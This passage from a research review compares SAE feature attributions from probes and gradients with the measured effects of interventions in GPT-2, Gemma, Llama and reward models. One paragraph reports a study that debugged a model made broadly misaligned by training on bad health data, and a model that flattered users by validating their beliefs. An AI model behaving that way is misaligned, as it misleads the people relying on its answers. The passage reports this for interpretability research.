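Even without these problems, an attribution could describe a probe correctly and still fail to predict how changing a feature affects GPT-2. Suppose two features always fire together, but GPT-2's later layers use only one of them. A probe could put all its weight on the other and classify just as well. Its attributions would be faithful to the probe, but changing the feature they highlight would have no effect on GPT-2.

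Another gap is that the probes predict whether a review is positive, while the measured output, the difference between the "wonderful" and "awful" logits, shows which of the two words GPT-2 rates as more likely to come next. A feature could indicate a positive review without making either word more likely at the end of a sentence. In the editing test, this output moved the wrong way in 23% of deletions and 30% of insertions. Xie and Al-Moubayed also chose the strength of their interventions using a different output, a probe at layer 11. The weak correlations could therefore come from the probe, the output, the baseline or the averaging, and the experiment isn't enough to determine which.

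In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) removed one of these possibilities by fitting probes to the model's own output, the log-probability of the correct answer. They studied GPT-2, Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. For each SAE feature, they compared the effect of zeroing it, the effect predicted by the model's gradient, and the effect implied by a probe on that feature's direction at the last token.

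The gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of the ablations that had any effect, while the probe did so in only 17% to 35%. Random guessing would get about 50%, but the probe could score lower because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. For 29% to 37% of features in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no effect while the gradient predicted one. Most of these features never fired at the last token, the only position where the probe could detect them.

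Guo and colleagues also proved that the gap between the two predictions is exactly:

probe's prediction − gradient's prediction = curvature term + correlated-feature term − covariance term

- The curvature term arises when the slope that the probe fits across prompts differs from the model's average local slope.
- The correlated-feature term arises when other activations usually change along with the one that the probe reads, but the intervention leaves them alone. The pair of features that fire together is an example.
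- The covariance term arises when the size of the change and the model's sensitivity to it vary together from prompt to prompt.

If the rest of the model is linear, its slope is the same everywhere, so the curvature and covariance terms are zero, but the correlated-feature term can still be large. A probe in front of a linear head can therefore mispredict the effect of an intervention even when it is fitted to the head's logit.

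The gradient matched the effect of small changes almost perfectly, but this mainly shows that the steps were small enough, because a gradient is defined by the effect of small changes. When Guo and colleagues raised features to five times their largest observed activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most features.

### Interventions in larger models

Xie and Al-Moubayed studied one small model, one layer, one SAE and one task. They write that no earlier work had systematically tested attributions for SAE features against interventions. This is somewhat overstated, because *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) had already used interventions to identify networks of SAE features that affect a language model's own output. The GPT-2 study started from probes instead.

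OpenAI researchers also attributed the model's own output. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts and estimated how much each SAE feature had favoured the misaligned answer. With g as the gradient of the loss on an answer, a as the activation, ā as its average over many prompts and d_i as the feature's direction, the attribution at each token is:

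δ_i = −(g · d_i) × ((a − ā) · d_i)

They averaged this over tokens and subtracted the aligned answer's average from the misaligned answer's. Then they strengthened or weakened the top 100 features and had GPT-5 grade the model's new answers. On average, these features changed misalignment more than the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. The strongest, which they named the "provocative" feature, increased misaligned answers by 53%. It also had the largest attribution in a second case, where a model validated users' beliefs too readily.

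This supports choosing features by attribution, but the test is easier than the one in GPT-2, because a method can put many influential features in its top 100 without ranking them correctly or predicting the size of their effects. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also warn that the approximation is poor when the gradient changes between the average activation and the actual one.

Features that respond to a concept are often poor at producing it. In Gemma 2 models, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features whose activations matched a concept were relatively ineffective at steering text towards it. Features chosen for their effect on the output worked much better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that picking features with the highest statistical scores was not the best way to steer. It also found that features close to a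 probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, so a probe can still help find candidates.

How well a probe's weights predict an intervention seems to depend on the concept. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, steering along each one until it had the same side effect on unrelated text. For sentiment, the best probe direction changed the model's preference for positive words about as much as the difference in average activations between positive and negative reviews. This fits the 0.410 correlation for raw weights in GPT-2. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference in averages. In medical question answering, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a correlation of −0.002 between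 a probe's confidence and the effect of steering. Xie and Al-Moubayed may therefore have picked a concept for which probe weights predict interventions unusually well.

Direct logit attribution has a similar problem in reward models, which score a language model's answers and usually end in a linear head. *reward-lens* (2026) compared the contributions of 64 attention and MLP components with the effect of replacing each component's activations, using one pair of answers in each of six tests. The rank correlation was never above 0.3 and was negative in three tests. In one test, the last MLP had the largest contribution, 5.60, but replacing the late MLPs' activations had almost no effect, while replacing the first MLP's changed the reward by 30.31.

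The first MLP acts mostly through later layers, and its direct contribution leaves out those effects. The last MLP is more puzzling, since almost nothing comes after it except the linear head. The baselines may be mismatched here too. If the replacement activations came from the other answer in the pair, and the last MLP added about 5.60 to the reward for both answers, swapping the activations would change almost nothing.
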